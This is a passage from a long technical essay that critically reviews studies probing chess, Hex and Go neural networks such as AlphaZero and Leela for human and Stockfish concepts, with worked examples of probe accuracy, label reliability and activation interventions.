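McGrath and colleagues attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish searches deeper when an exchange is under way, so its evaluation function doesn't have to anticipate the recapture. AlphaZero's search, on their account, runs to a fixed depth and may stop halfway through the exchange. To evaluate that position well without further search, the network has to allow for the recapture. The researchers call such an error a "difference of opinion" rather than a simple failure of the probe.

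Later work makes it more plausible that a chess network can look ahead in this way. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a Leela network represents future moves and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Where the network found a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same kind of network can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Seeing that a queen can be captured requires looking only one move ahead. These findings support the explanation but do not confirm it for the 12 positions, because Leela's network has a different architecture from AlphaZero's.

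With their searches running, both programs would find that White can recapture and that the game is roughly level. They differ in whether the evaluation or the search accounts for the recapture. Stockfish's total score is a label for the position as it stands, while AlphaZero's network has learned to predict how the game will end. "Difference of opinion" is therefore still a misleading name for this mismatch, which is closer to the one in Othello than to two grandmasters disagreeing about a king's safety. A researcher could test this explanation by letting Stockfish play out all the captures before calculating the label, and then training the probe again. If the explanation is right, the 12 errors should shrink.

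The method is also much better at finding large differences than subtle ones. On the beginner's scale, a disagreement about whether to count a queen is worth 9 points, or 81 when squared, while a disagreement worth half a pawn is only 0.25 when squared. The largest errors will therefore tend to involve queens. If AlphaZero valued a pair of bishops more highly than Stockfish does, the difference would appear as a small error in each of thousands of positions, too small to put any of them in the top 0.05%.

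### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from Stockfish's terms

McGrath and colleagues also ran the prediction in the other direction. They no longer used the activations. They took the concepts as inputs and tried to predict the value that the network outputs for a position:

predicted value = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores for the position, and the function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The weights show how strongly each concept is associated with AlphaZero's evaluation at a given stage of training.

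"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicts the network's evaluation from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights for the pieces, measured in pawns, had settled close to their conventional values. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's evaluation fits ordinary ideas about material, because the weights come from the network's own output and not from a labelling rule.

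They then used six of Stockfish's terms, rescaling each so that their weights could be compared. In the preprint, material comes into use at 16,000 training steps, while space emerges late and has little weight. In the journal version, which gives confidence intervals based on three training runs, the weights of material and space both differ reliably from zero at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps and become substantial only from 32,000, when probes also begin to predict many of these concepts from the activations. In both versions, imbalance ends up with a weight close to zero, although probes can read it from the early layers.

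The six terms are correlated, so their weights need careful interpretation. For example, a player with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so the weight on mobility can partly reflect material. The regression also uses each term as Stockfish computes it. It can show that AlphaZero's evaluation tends to rise with Stockfish's threats score, but it can't change the relative values of attacking a rook and attacking a queen, which are fixed within that score.

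The games provide some independent support. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, that the version from 32,000 steps had largely overcome this weakness, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in judging king safety. His assessment matches the order in which the terms gained weight. But Kramnik and Stockfish's programmers share the vocabulary of chess players, so both could have missed a quality that chess players have no word for.

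The probing did not change anything inside the network, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Establishing whether AlphaZero uses a concept when it chooses a move requires a different kind of experiment.

### Why r² can't reveal a shared judgement

The preprint discusses subjective concepts in a passage that the main text of the journal version leaves out. McGrath and colleagues say there that Stockfish 8 gives them a notion of "ground truth", though they admit that the choice of engine is arbitrary. They also say that no clear threshold between an r² of 0 and an r² of 1 marks a concept as present. They find a sharp rise in r² during training more convincing than any particular score.

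Sandmann and colleagues answer the complaint about arbitrary labels by treating Stockfish's terms as functions whose workings people can understand, not as an authority on who is winning. The existence of stronger engines therefore doesn't matter to them. This defence is reasonable as long as the claims are about Stockfish's functions, for example that a network prefers moves that raise Stockfish's king-safety score. The problem returns when a researcher shortens this to "the network prefers to keep its king safe", because Stockfish's function may differ from the general idea of king safety.

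Even if everyone agreed to use Stockfish's formula, r² could not show whether a network weighs the ingredients in the same way. Suppose that a concept has two ingredients. Let a be a score for a player's attacks on undefended pieces, and let b be a score for pawn advances that would attack a more valuable piece. Assume that a and b are independent and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The labelling rule cares mostly about undefended pieces, and the network cares mostly about pawn advances:

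label: y = 3a + b

network's valuation: m = a + 3b

First, suppose that a layer holds only the finished valuation m. The best a linear probe can do is multiply m by the covariance of y and m, divided by the variance of m. Because a and b are independent, the covariance is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, and y and m each have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The best weight is therefore 6/10 = 0.6. The probe's error is

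3a + b − 0.6(a + 3b) = 2.4a − 0.8b

which has a variance of 5.76 + 0.64 = 6.4. So r² is 1 − 6.4/10 = 0.36.

Now suppose that an earlier layer holds a and b as separate numbers. A probe can give them weights of 3 and 1 and predict the label perfectly, so r² is 1. This is true even if the next layer combines them as a + 3b, which reverses the labelling rule's weights. The probe's weights come from the labels, so they don't show how the network weighs a and b.

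| What the layer holds | Best prediction of 3a + b | r² |
|---|---|---|
| a and b separately | 3a + b | 1 |
| only a | 3a | 0.9 |
| only a + 3b | 0.6(a + 3b) | 0.36 |
| only b | b | 0.1 |

A layer that holds only *a* and nothing about pawn advances still scores 0.9, because *a* accounts for most of the variation in the label. The high score for Stockfish's total may have a similar cause, since Sandmann and colleagues note that the material term dominates it. A probe that predicted only material well could probably get much of the way to an r² of 0.75.

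A low score doesn't prove that the network differs from the labelling rule either. A layer could hold 3a + b mixed with unrelated noise in a network that matches the rule exactly. If the noise has a variance of about 17.8, r² is 10/(10 + 17.8), which is again 0.36.

The example also narrows the possible explanations for AlphaZero's low score for threats. If a linear probe could decode every component of Stockfish's threats term from a layer, it could also weight them as Stockfish does, regardless of how AlphaZero used them afterwards. A difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish weight the components can therefore lower r² only if the layer no longer represents them separately. Otherwise the low score must have another cause, such as the penalty on the probe's weights or a step in Stockfish's formula that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

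A researcher could probe for each ingredient separately, with one probe for undefended pieces, another for pawn advances and so on. These labels would have a ground truth, so low scores would mean that the information was missing or hard to read. High scores would show that AlphaZero has the ingredients, but not how much each one counts. To find that out, the researcher would have to see how AlphaZero's evaluations and moves respond when the ingredients change.

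## Checking probed concepts against how the program plays

A program's games provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's labelling rule, since the rules of chess determine who won. If a network plays worse without some piece of information, or wins positions that nobody could win without it, that information must affect its play. A probe alone can't show this, because a network may encode a concept without using it to choose moves. Three studies have checked concepts against play in different ways, and they give good evidence about whether a network uses a concept. But play is a poor substitute for missing labels, because researchers still have to decide which positions and moves involve the concept.

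### Hiding concepts from Stockfish's training data

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the neural network that replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function and compared the evaluations of the two. They later summarised the network as emphasising dynamic concepts, which chess players contrast with lasting features such as pawn structure, and as evaluating king safety differently from the hand-written function. Because king safety has no ground truth, the comparison can't show which of the two is closer to what players mean by a safe king.

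In their next study, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) chose six concepts that anyone can check by looking at the pieces. For example, a side has a bishop pair advantage when it has two bishops and its opponent does not. They wanted to know how much each concept contributes to playing strength, and whether a probe's accuracy indicates the size of that contribution.

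To measure each concept's importance, they trained a separate copy of Stockfish's network on data that excluded every position containing that concept. Each of these copies then played 9,000 games against a copy trained on all the data. Its shortfall in Elo, the chess rating scale, measures how much the missing positions contributed to playing strength.

| Concept hidden during training | Win rate | Elo drop |
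|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers made up the last concept as a control, expecting it to be irrelevant. Hiding it made no significant difference.

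They then trained probes on a million positions from human games, using the activations after the network's second layer. Besides a linear probe, they tried a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The correlation between a probe's accuracy and the Elo drop was between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the probe. All the probes predicted the two bishops and the two knights almost equally well, even though hiding the bishops lowered Elo about twice as much as hiding the knights. This makes sense because counting bishops is no harder than counting knights. If the activations contain the pieces, a probe can read both counts, regardless of how the network uses them.

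Pálsson and Björnsson also probed each restricted network for the concept they had hidden from it, and calculated how far the probe's accuracy fell compared with the unrestricted network. This fall matched the concept's importance better, correlating with the Elo drop at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural-network probe. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common control, didn't help. They conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to a concept's importance, and recommend more complex probes, and retraining where it is feasible.

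Six concepts are too few to rank the methods with confidence. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.73 over six points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97, and one of 0.92 has an interval from about 0.43 to 0.99. The researchers also tried to predict each concept's Elo drop from the results for the other five. Using only a probe's accuracy, they were off by 8.8 to 9.8 points on average. Guessing the average of the other five drops would give an error of about 10.2 points, so accuracy added very little. Using the fall in the neural-network probe's accuracy reduced the error to 3.7 points. But calculating that fall requires retraining the network, and the concept's importance can then be measured directly by having the retrained network play.

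Their case against linear probes also rests on an experiment with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed a board represented by 768 numbers into 32 and restored it almost perfectly. Whatever a probe can read from the reconstruction must have passed through those 32 numbers. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, while the reconstruction kept improving. A neural-network probe didn't have this problem. The linear probe's falling accuracy therefore wrongly suggested that information had been lost, although compressing a whole board into 32 numbers is an extreme example.

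A network trained without a concept's positions still has to evaluate such positions when they come up in a game, so the Elo drop measures the effect of extrapolating wrongly rather than of lacking the concept. The copy that never saw a bishop pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, and the copy that never saw a knight pair advantage overvalued the second knight. If a network could infer a concept's value from other positions, hiding the concept would lower its Elo only slightly, even if the concept influenced every game. Pálsson and Björnsson add that they may also have removed other valuable concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. They tried to limit this by choosing concepts whose removal discarded less than 14% of the data and left all phases of the game well represented.

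### Hex positions that require the right reply

Some concepts in Hex are closer to strategy than piece counts are, but still have exact definitions. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. Pieces never move or leave the board. New players learn to recognise certain patterns, such as the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

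Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied a network trained the same way as AlphaZero to play Hex on a 9×9 board. They chose seven patterns that help a player connect and two that mark cells not worth filling. One of the two is the dead cell, which can't affect the result whichever player fills it.

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. The positive examples contained the pattern along with some random enemy pieces, and the negative examples had the pattern's pieces scattered over the board. They trained linear probes on each layer and measured their selectivity. For the control task, they applied the same shuffle to the cells of every board, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns.

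The probes were paired with 100 test positions per concept. Each bridge position has a bridge connected to the edges and an opponent's chain that threatens to win. The opponent then fills one of the bridge's two cells. The program wins if it fills the other and loses otherwise. Dead cells have no winning reply to look for, so the program passes the test if it leaves the cell empty while it plays the game out against itself.

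By the end of training, the program could use all seven helpful patterns to win, and probes could decode them. Results on the test positions began to improve about halfway through training, before probe accuracy did. The program's search also began to pass the tests before the network's move predictions did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, since training teaches the network to predict the search's choices.

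Another explanation is that when the opponent is about to win, a program can find the saving move by searching through possible replies, without encoding anything about bridges. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that every one of these tests could be described as interrupting the opponent's nearly finished chain. But the pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, so the particular pattern probably matters too.

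The layer where a concept was easiest to decode depended on the situation. Probes did best in the final layers when the pattern was connected to the edges and could win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when the same pattern was only useful in the long run. A researcher who probed a single layer could therefore come to different conclusions about bridges, even with the same definition, depending on the boards used to train the probe.

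The clearest failures were in the tests of cells not worth filling, where the program still made pointless moves 25% of the time at the end of training. Selectivity was also lower for these concepts, but the network may still have learned them. Its training rewarded only winning, with no bonus for winning quickly, so it lost nothing by filling a dead cell when it was certain to win. In one endgame that the program had practically won, nearly every move had an estimated value close to the maximum, and the program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The pass rate for the helpful patterns also fell when the researchers removed the opponent's threat to win.

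A behavioural test also needs a labelling rule, because somebody has to decide which moves count as using the concept. The rule for dead cells assumes that a good player doesn't waste moves, but the program's training doesn't enforce this. The forced positions avoid this problem because the wrong move loses the game.

The study also leaves open whether the network uses the information that the probes decode. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not test whether the program makes mistakes on the boards where its activations do not encode the pattern.

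### The effect of preferred moves on Stockfish's scores

For composite concepts in chess, Sandmann and colleagues used a method that involves no probe. They studied the move-predicting network of Leela Chess Zero, without search. By switching off the contributions of all later layers, they could see which moves the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. They then recoded Stockfish 8's terms from White and Black to "mine" and "opponent", as in the Othello relabelling, and calculated how these moves would change them:

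preference of layer ℓ for concept c = Σ over legal moves m of p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the probability of move m at layer ℓ. Suppose the three legal moves change the king-safety score by +20, 0 and −40. If an early layer gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its preference is 4 + 0 − 20 = −16. If a later layer gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its preference is 12 + 0 − 4 = +8. The later layer gives more probability to the move that makes the king safer by Stockfish's measure.

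A probe measures what someone could read from a layer's activations, while this method measures how the layer's top-ranked moves would change the board. The results can therefore differ, since a layer may encode the exact king-safety score even though the score has no effect on its top-ranked moves. Those moves may also raise the score when the layer doesn't encode king safety, for instance because it ranks castling highly for some other reason.

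Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers on average favoured aggressive moves, which increase threats against the opponent and expose the opponent's king. The last layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues connect this shift to what they call forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move is the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. In 98.3% of these puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network finally chooses a quiet move instead.

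Forgotten puzzles show that what a network encodes can differ from what it plays, even within a single decision. A probe could still predict the player's move after next in them with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Interrupting the flow of this information made the correct move less likely, so the network was using it, but the final layer still ranked another move higher. Lovering and colleagues regard failure on a simple forced test as good evidence that a concept isn't represented. Forgotten puzzles weaken that inference, because a network can compute the right answer and then override it.

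To test whether a preference for safety causes the override, the researchers changed the activations directly. For each concept, they found the direction in which a small change most increases the network's final preference for that concept, averaged over many positions. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction while the network was solving puzzles. Reducing the emphasis on opponent threats at layer 13 raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Across 10,000 puzzles, the best setting gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random directions, tested in the same way, had much less effect.

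This is good evidence that something related to Stockfish's threats term affects the network's moves. It is harder to say whether that something is the concept people mean by "threat". A direction that made the network more willing to capture pieces would also help it solve more puzzles, because many solutions begin with a capture. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each of 31 concepts picks out captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. Concepts that picked these out more clearly also tended to improve puzzle-solving more, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 for two measures of improvement. Both players' threats and the opponent's king safety still improved puzzle-solving more than this relationship predicts. The player's own king safety did only slightly better than predicted, and it helped only in the last layers. The evidence for a specific concept is therefore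 fairly strong for threats but weak for the player's own king safety.

### Activations outside the normal range

Changing activations also risks putting the network in a state that no real position produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both of which lie on the disc's edge, the result is (1, 1). That point is about 1.41 from the centre, so no natural input of that class would produce it. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

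An intervention can push a network's activations outside their natural range. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a normally dormant pathway, because that pathway may produce the behaviour they predicted. The experiment would then seem to confirm their account of how the network works, even though the network doesn't normally use that pathway. How much this matters depends on the claim being tested, and Grant and colleagues don't consider an intervention invalid just because it leaves the natural range.

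The puzzle experiment is open to this objection. Its best setting adds a vector half as long as the average activation to all 64 squares at once, but the method for choosing the direction accounts only for the effect of very small steps. The comparison with random directions shows that not just any disturbance has the same effect, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, which a random direction would be unlikely to activate.

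Another observation favours the researchers' explanation. When they changed the activations at layer 2, the network solved some puzzles it had previously failed. In these puzzles, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the final layer. We would expect this if the change weakened the normal override. It is harder to explain if the change gave the network a new way to find the solution early on.

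Pálsson and Björnsson avoided the problem by retraining the network without editing its activations. But the restricted copies then had to play kinds of positions that were missing from their training, so their inputs were unfamiliar.

### Changing one chess concept at a time

A researcher could also edit the position instead of the network. In Othello, a researcher can flip one disc without changing any other square. In chess, no single square determines king safety, so an edit meant to change it can change other concepts too. For example, if White's king is on g1, removing the pawn on g2 makes the king less safe but also changes the material score. It leaves the g-file half-open, which can make White's rooks more active. The pawn also guarded f3, so a knight there may lose its defender, which affects threats. Putting the pawn on another file restores the material but changes the pawn structure,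 and possibly the space score.

These side effects can make a network appear to use a concept that it ignores. If an evaluation gives 4 points for each unit of mobility and nothing for king safety, an edit that raises king safety by 2 units and mobility by 1 will raise the evaluation by 4. A researcher who records only king safety would conclude that each unit of it is worth 2 points. A second edit that raises king safety by 2 and leaves mobility unchanged would reveal the mistake, because the evaluation would stay the same. With enough edits that have different side effects, a researcher can separate the concepts. But this corrects only for the side effects the researcher measures, and Stockfish's list of terms may not include them all.

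Forced test positions for king safety would present a similar difficulty. In Hex, the definition of a bridge determines which reply completes it. In chess, a researcher could collect positions in which only one defensive move avoids defeat, and use a strong engine to confirm that the move is necessary. But the engine couldn't confirm that king safety is the reason, since the same move might also save a rook. Someone who understands chess well would have to decide which positions really test king safety, so the test would depend on that person's idea of the concept.

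## Positions and moves labelled by human experts

Human experts can label ideas that nobody has turned into a formula, such as a well-placed knight in chess or good shape in Go. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used chess positions that experts had sorted by theme, and concluded that the deeper layers of a strong chess network match human concepts less closely than the earlier layers do. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) labelled Go positions by the terms in players' comments, and found these terms easiest to predict from the later layers. Most of the chess labels were made to test engines, and the Go comments were written to teach weaker players. Neither group of experts set out to record every concept in a position, so a probe's low score may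 reflect what they left out.

### Themes that describe the best move

Most of the chess labels come from the Strategic Test Suite, which Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan started around 2008 to help programmers test how well their engines handle strategy. According to jomega, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, the suite has 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes. Each position has one theme, a best move worth 10 points, and usually a few alternatives worth less.

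The names of the themes can be misleading. Chess players use "outpost" for a square in or near the opponent's half where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. But Natarajan (posting as swami, 2009) announced the outpost theme in *STS (v3.0)* as "Knight Outposts, Centralization and Repositioning". In all its positions, the best move is a knight move. The knight may occupy a weak square, go to the centre or step back to take a better route. In the tenth position, for example, the best move retreats White's knight from c3 to d1, on White's first rank.

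Other themes also describe the kind of move to play. For "Center Control", *STS (v12.0)* (Swaminathan, 2010) specifies moves that place a piece in the centre and excludes pawn moves, although players normally say that pawns control the centre too. The Strategic Test Suite's *9. Advancement of a/b/c Pawns* describes advancing one of those three pawns. So the labels are closer to "the best move here is a knight move" than to "this position contains an outpost".

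The themes also overlap. Swaminathan names d4, e4, d5 and e5 as the four most important central squares. In 49 of the 100 positions in the knight theme, the best move puts a knight on one of these squares. Those positions would fit "Center Control" just as well, but the suite gives each position only one theme.

A program can also find the right moves for reasons unrelated to the theme. In the forum thread *'STS' Test Suite* (2009), Allard Siemelink reported that a new version of his engine, Bright, had solved 93 of the 100 positions in the "Undermining" theme. The main change was better evaluation of king safety. He still didn't know what undermining was, and asked what it could be if not king safety.

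The listed best moves are fairly reliable, but some can be disputed. For the knight theme, Natarajan proposed about 190 positions and Corbit kept 100. At least two leading engines had to agree on each move, and Corbit analysed each position for nearly six hours. When jomega later gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, it chose a different move in 220 of the 1,500. In one of these positions, Stockfish picked the listed move in less than a tenth of a second and had switched to another by three seconds, but jomega found that it returned to the listed move in a deeper search.

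### Six themes in a chess transformer

Lomasov and colleagues studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo without search. The transformer divides its input into a sequence of 79 units called tokens. Most of them describe the position, and one represents a move. Each of the network's 18 layers produces an activation of 1,024 numbers for every token.

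The researchers chose six themes from the suite: knight outposts, centre control, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, queenside pawn advances, and kingside pawn advances. They also collected 240 positions, 40 for each theme, from strong players' games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Experts rated above 2200 annotated these positions. Because the variant makes memorised openings useless, the researchers used it to test whether the network recognises the themes in unfamiliar settings.

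Each Chess960 position was selected as a clear example of its theme. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out the borderline positions where experts are most likely to disagree. Lomasov and colleagues don't report how many experts judged each position or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how much of a probe's error comes from disagreement among the experts.

They also don't say how they chose the negative examples, which they describe only as boards without the concept. If the negatives were simply positions from the other five themes, some of them would contain the concept. Suppose a fifth of the negative examples for knight outposts do. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a perfect detector would then have 10% of its answers marked wrong. The test probably was balanced, because the researchers report scores near 50% for deeper layers.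 If the test had used all 500 positions from the other themes as negatives, a probe that always answered "no" would have scored 83%.

They trained three kinds of probe:

- The concept vector is a list of weights v chosen so that v·z is higher for positive examples than for negative ones, with a penalty that favours using few weights.
- Logistic regression is the usual linear probe for yes-or-no labels, with a similar penalty.
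- The sequence-aware probe is a small neural network that combines the activations of all 79 tokens.

The concept vector and the logistic regression use only the activation at the move token. The formula given for the concept vector is incomplete, because it is minimized when every weight is zero, and a vector of zeros can't distinguish anything. The training must have included something else, such as a required margin or early stopping.

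Lomasov and colleagues ran four tests with each probe. The table gives the accuracy of the concept vector, in per cent.

| Theme | Standard chess only | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a/b/c pawns | 83.29 | 76.53 | 82.71 | 74.20 |
| Advance of f/g/h pawns | 84.60 | 75.83 | 83.85 | 68.65 |
| Centre control | 77.19 | 72.91 | 82.81 | 74.60 |
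| Knight outposts | 83.60 | 72.36 | 82.18 | 72.49 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33 | 71.25 | 78.32 | 65.61 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68 | 74.59 | 86.92 | 76.46 |

Logistic regression did somewhat worse, and the sequence-aware probe did much worse, with scores of 79.60% and 62.33% for knight outposts on standard chess. The researchers suggest that the sequence-aware probe scored low because the information is organised in an increasingly alien way across the whole sequence. But this probe could match logistic regression almost exactly by using only the move token. The information is therefore available to it, and its low scores must come from how it was trained. This may be because it has about twice as many weights to learn from the same few examples.

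### Lower accuracy on Chess960

For all six themes, all three probes were less accurate on Chess960 than on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The actual drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6.

Individual drops are also uncertain, because a score of 72% on 40 positive and 40 negative test positions has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 18 drops come from the same positions, so they aren't independent, but their consistency makes it likely that accuracy really fell.

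Memorisation is one possible reason, but the labelling rule may also have changed along with the positions. In the standard set, "knight outposts" includes retreats and moves to the centre. Lomasov and colleagues illustrate the term with knights protected by pawns deep in the opponent's position, which is its ordinary meaning. If the Chess960 experts used that narrower meaning, a probe trained on the standard set would do worse on their positions even if the network represented both sets equally well.

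The move token may also lower the probe's score on Chess960. The researchers recorded activations for the move the network chose, and its play drops to nearly amateur level on Chess960. Suppose an expert labels a position "knight outposts" because a knight move is best, but the network picks a rook move. The probe then has to find the knight theme in an activation for a rook move, so the network's poor play would lower the score, whatever the network represents about knights. Supplying the experts' preferred move in both sets would remove this problem.

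The probes may also have learned features that are typical of standard positions and don't carry over. In that case, adding some Chess960 positions to the training set should help. The combined test had 100 standard and 40 Chess960 positions for each theme, and the concept vector scored 82.18% on knight outposts. If it was still 83.60% accurate on the standard positions, its accuracy x on the others follows from

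(100 × 83.60 + 40 × x) / 140 = 82.18

which gives x ≈ 78.6. The combined training would have recovered more than half of the 11-point drop. This is only a rough estimate, because Lomasov and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. The pattern isn't uniform either. For open files, logistic regression fell from 72.86% on standard chess to 65.91% on the combined set.

For several themes, probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse on Chess960 than probes trained on standard chess. The researchers find this counterintuitive and suggest that the network has more trouble interpreting these positions. A simpler explanation is that the probes had too little training data. Five-fold cross-validation leaves only 32 positive Chess960 positions per theme to train a probe with 1,024 weights.

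### Lower accuracy in later layers

Lomasov and colleagues tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Logistic regression was 70–85% accurate in the early layers and typically 50–65% accurate by layer 15, and the other probes followed the same trend. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the early layers are closer to human thinking than the late layers are.

The labels are the same at every layer, so overlapping themes and unclear negatives can't explain this decline by themselves. The choice of token could explain it, because in the early layers the activation at the move token probably still consists largely of information about which move it is. That alone would reveal a lot about the theme. Only knights move in an L shape, so the starting and landing squares are enough to identify a knight move. An advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn starts on one of those files, and a move classed as centre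 control usually ends on a central square.

In later layers, the network has to turn this activation into a judgement of how good the move is, and it may no longer need to keep the move's squares in a form that a linear probe can read. The probe would then lose accuracy with depth even if the network had never represented any of the six concepts. The probe that reads all the tokens could also lose accuracy, since the move token is one of them.

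A researcher could check this by training a classifier on the chosen move alone. If it predicted the themes about as accurately as the probe at layer 2, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the early layers process chess as humans do. Lomasov and colleagues report neither this control nor results for an untrained network. The network may also discard information after using it, as AlphaZero may do with material imbalance.

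The decline seems real because it appears consistently across themes and probes. It shows that the theme becomes harder to read from the activations the researchers examined. Calling the later layers alien is a stronger claim that would need evidence of what distinctions those layers encode instead.

### AlphaZero on the same test suite

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) got a very different result from the same suite. Before using their method to look for new concepts in AlphaZero, they tested it on known ones, including 14 of the suite's 15 themes (they left out centre control because its file was irregularly formatted). In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, their concept vectors satisfied 92% of the constraints on held-out examples.

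Taken at face value, this suggests that human themes are easy to find even late in a strong network. But a constraint in this study is a different kind of test. For each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search and kept the line of play it preferred, along with a line it had rejected. They then looked for a vector v such that, at each of the first five steps,

v·z(preferred line) ≥ v·z(rejected line)

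Because both lines start from the same position, the test measures whether the vector ranks AlphaZero's preferred continuation above a worse one, not whether it can tell a knight theme from a pawn theme.

A vector could pass this test without containing anything specific to the theme. The researchers picked rejected lines that AlphaZero valued at least 0.2 lower, on its scale from −1 to 1. The network computes its evaluation from the information in layer 19, so a direction that only meant "good for the player to move" could satisfy many of the constraints in all 14 themes. Applying the vector for knight outposts to the pairs from a pawn theme would show whether this happened. If the vector did just as well there, the 92% would be little evidence that it represents anything specific to knights.

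The scoring also differs. Schut and colleagues count correctly ordered pairs, whereas Lomasov and colleagues count the positions that logistic regression puts on the correct side of a threshold, which is a harder test. If the scores of positive and negative examples follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with 79.6% accuracy at the best threshold would order about 88% of the pairs correctly. The networks and the sizes of their activations also differ, so the gap between 92% and 50–65% can't be attributed to AlphaZero having more human-like later layers.

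Schut and colleagues also tested vectors for Stockfish's evaluation terms, this time comparing different positions. They used the 5% of positions that scored highest on a term as positive examples and drew negative ones from the rest. These vectors satisfied 76% of the constraints in layer 19. Both the design and the result are closer to those of Lomasov and colleagues, although the concepts differ.

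The 92% is also somewhat doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by theme gives 100% for twelve themes and 90% for the other two, which averages about 99%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. With 100 positions per theme, each vector was tested on only 10 to 20 held-out positions. But the vectors did nearly as well when the researchers trained them on only 10 to 25 positions, so a few examples are enough for this easier comparison, but may not have been enough for Lomasov and colleagues' probes.

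Schut and colleagues also pushed AlphaZero's activations towards a theme's vector and had the network choose moves without search. The network solved more of that theme's positions, and vectors that did better on held-out constraints helped more, so the vectors do affect play. But a vector for good moves in general would help with any theme, so the experiment needs the same comparison between themes before it can count as evidence for a specific concept.

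### Terms from Go comments

Tomlin and colleagues took their labels from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board and try to surround territory. The researchers collected 10,000 games with move-by-move comments in English. The 9,524 games played on the full 19×19 board had 458,182 comments in total, with a median length of 14 words.

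The researchers took the 30 most common terms from an online Go vocabulary. These range from concrete terms such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move, to vague ones such as "sente", which roughly means having the initiative. They labelled each position by searching its comment for these terms. For comparison, they added 60 control words, including very common ones such as "the" and words about as frequent as the Go terms. They also wrote rules that find four patterns directly on the board. One rule defines a wall as a row or column of at least four connected stones of the same colour.

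Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. They trained one to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and it reached roughly 1900 Elo on a Go server. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero. They trained a separate linear probe on the raw board and on each layer, and reported the AUROC for the best layer.

| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
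|---|---|---|
| Board patterns found by rules (average of 4) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average of 30) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "pincer" (attack on a corner approach) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
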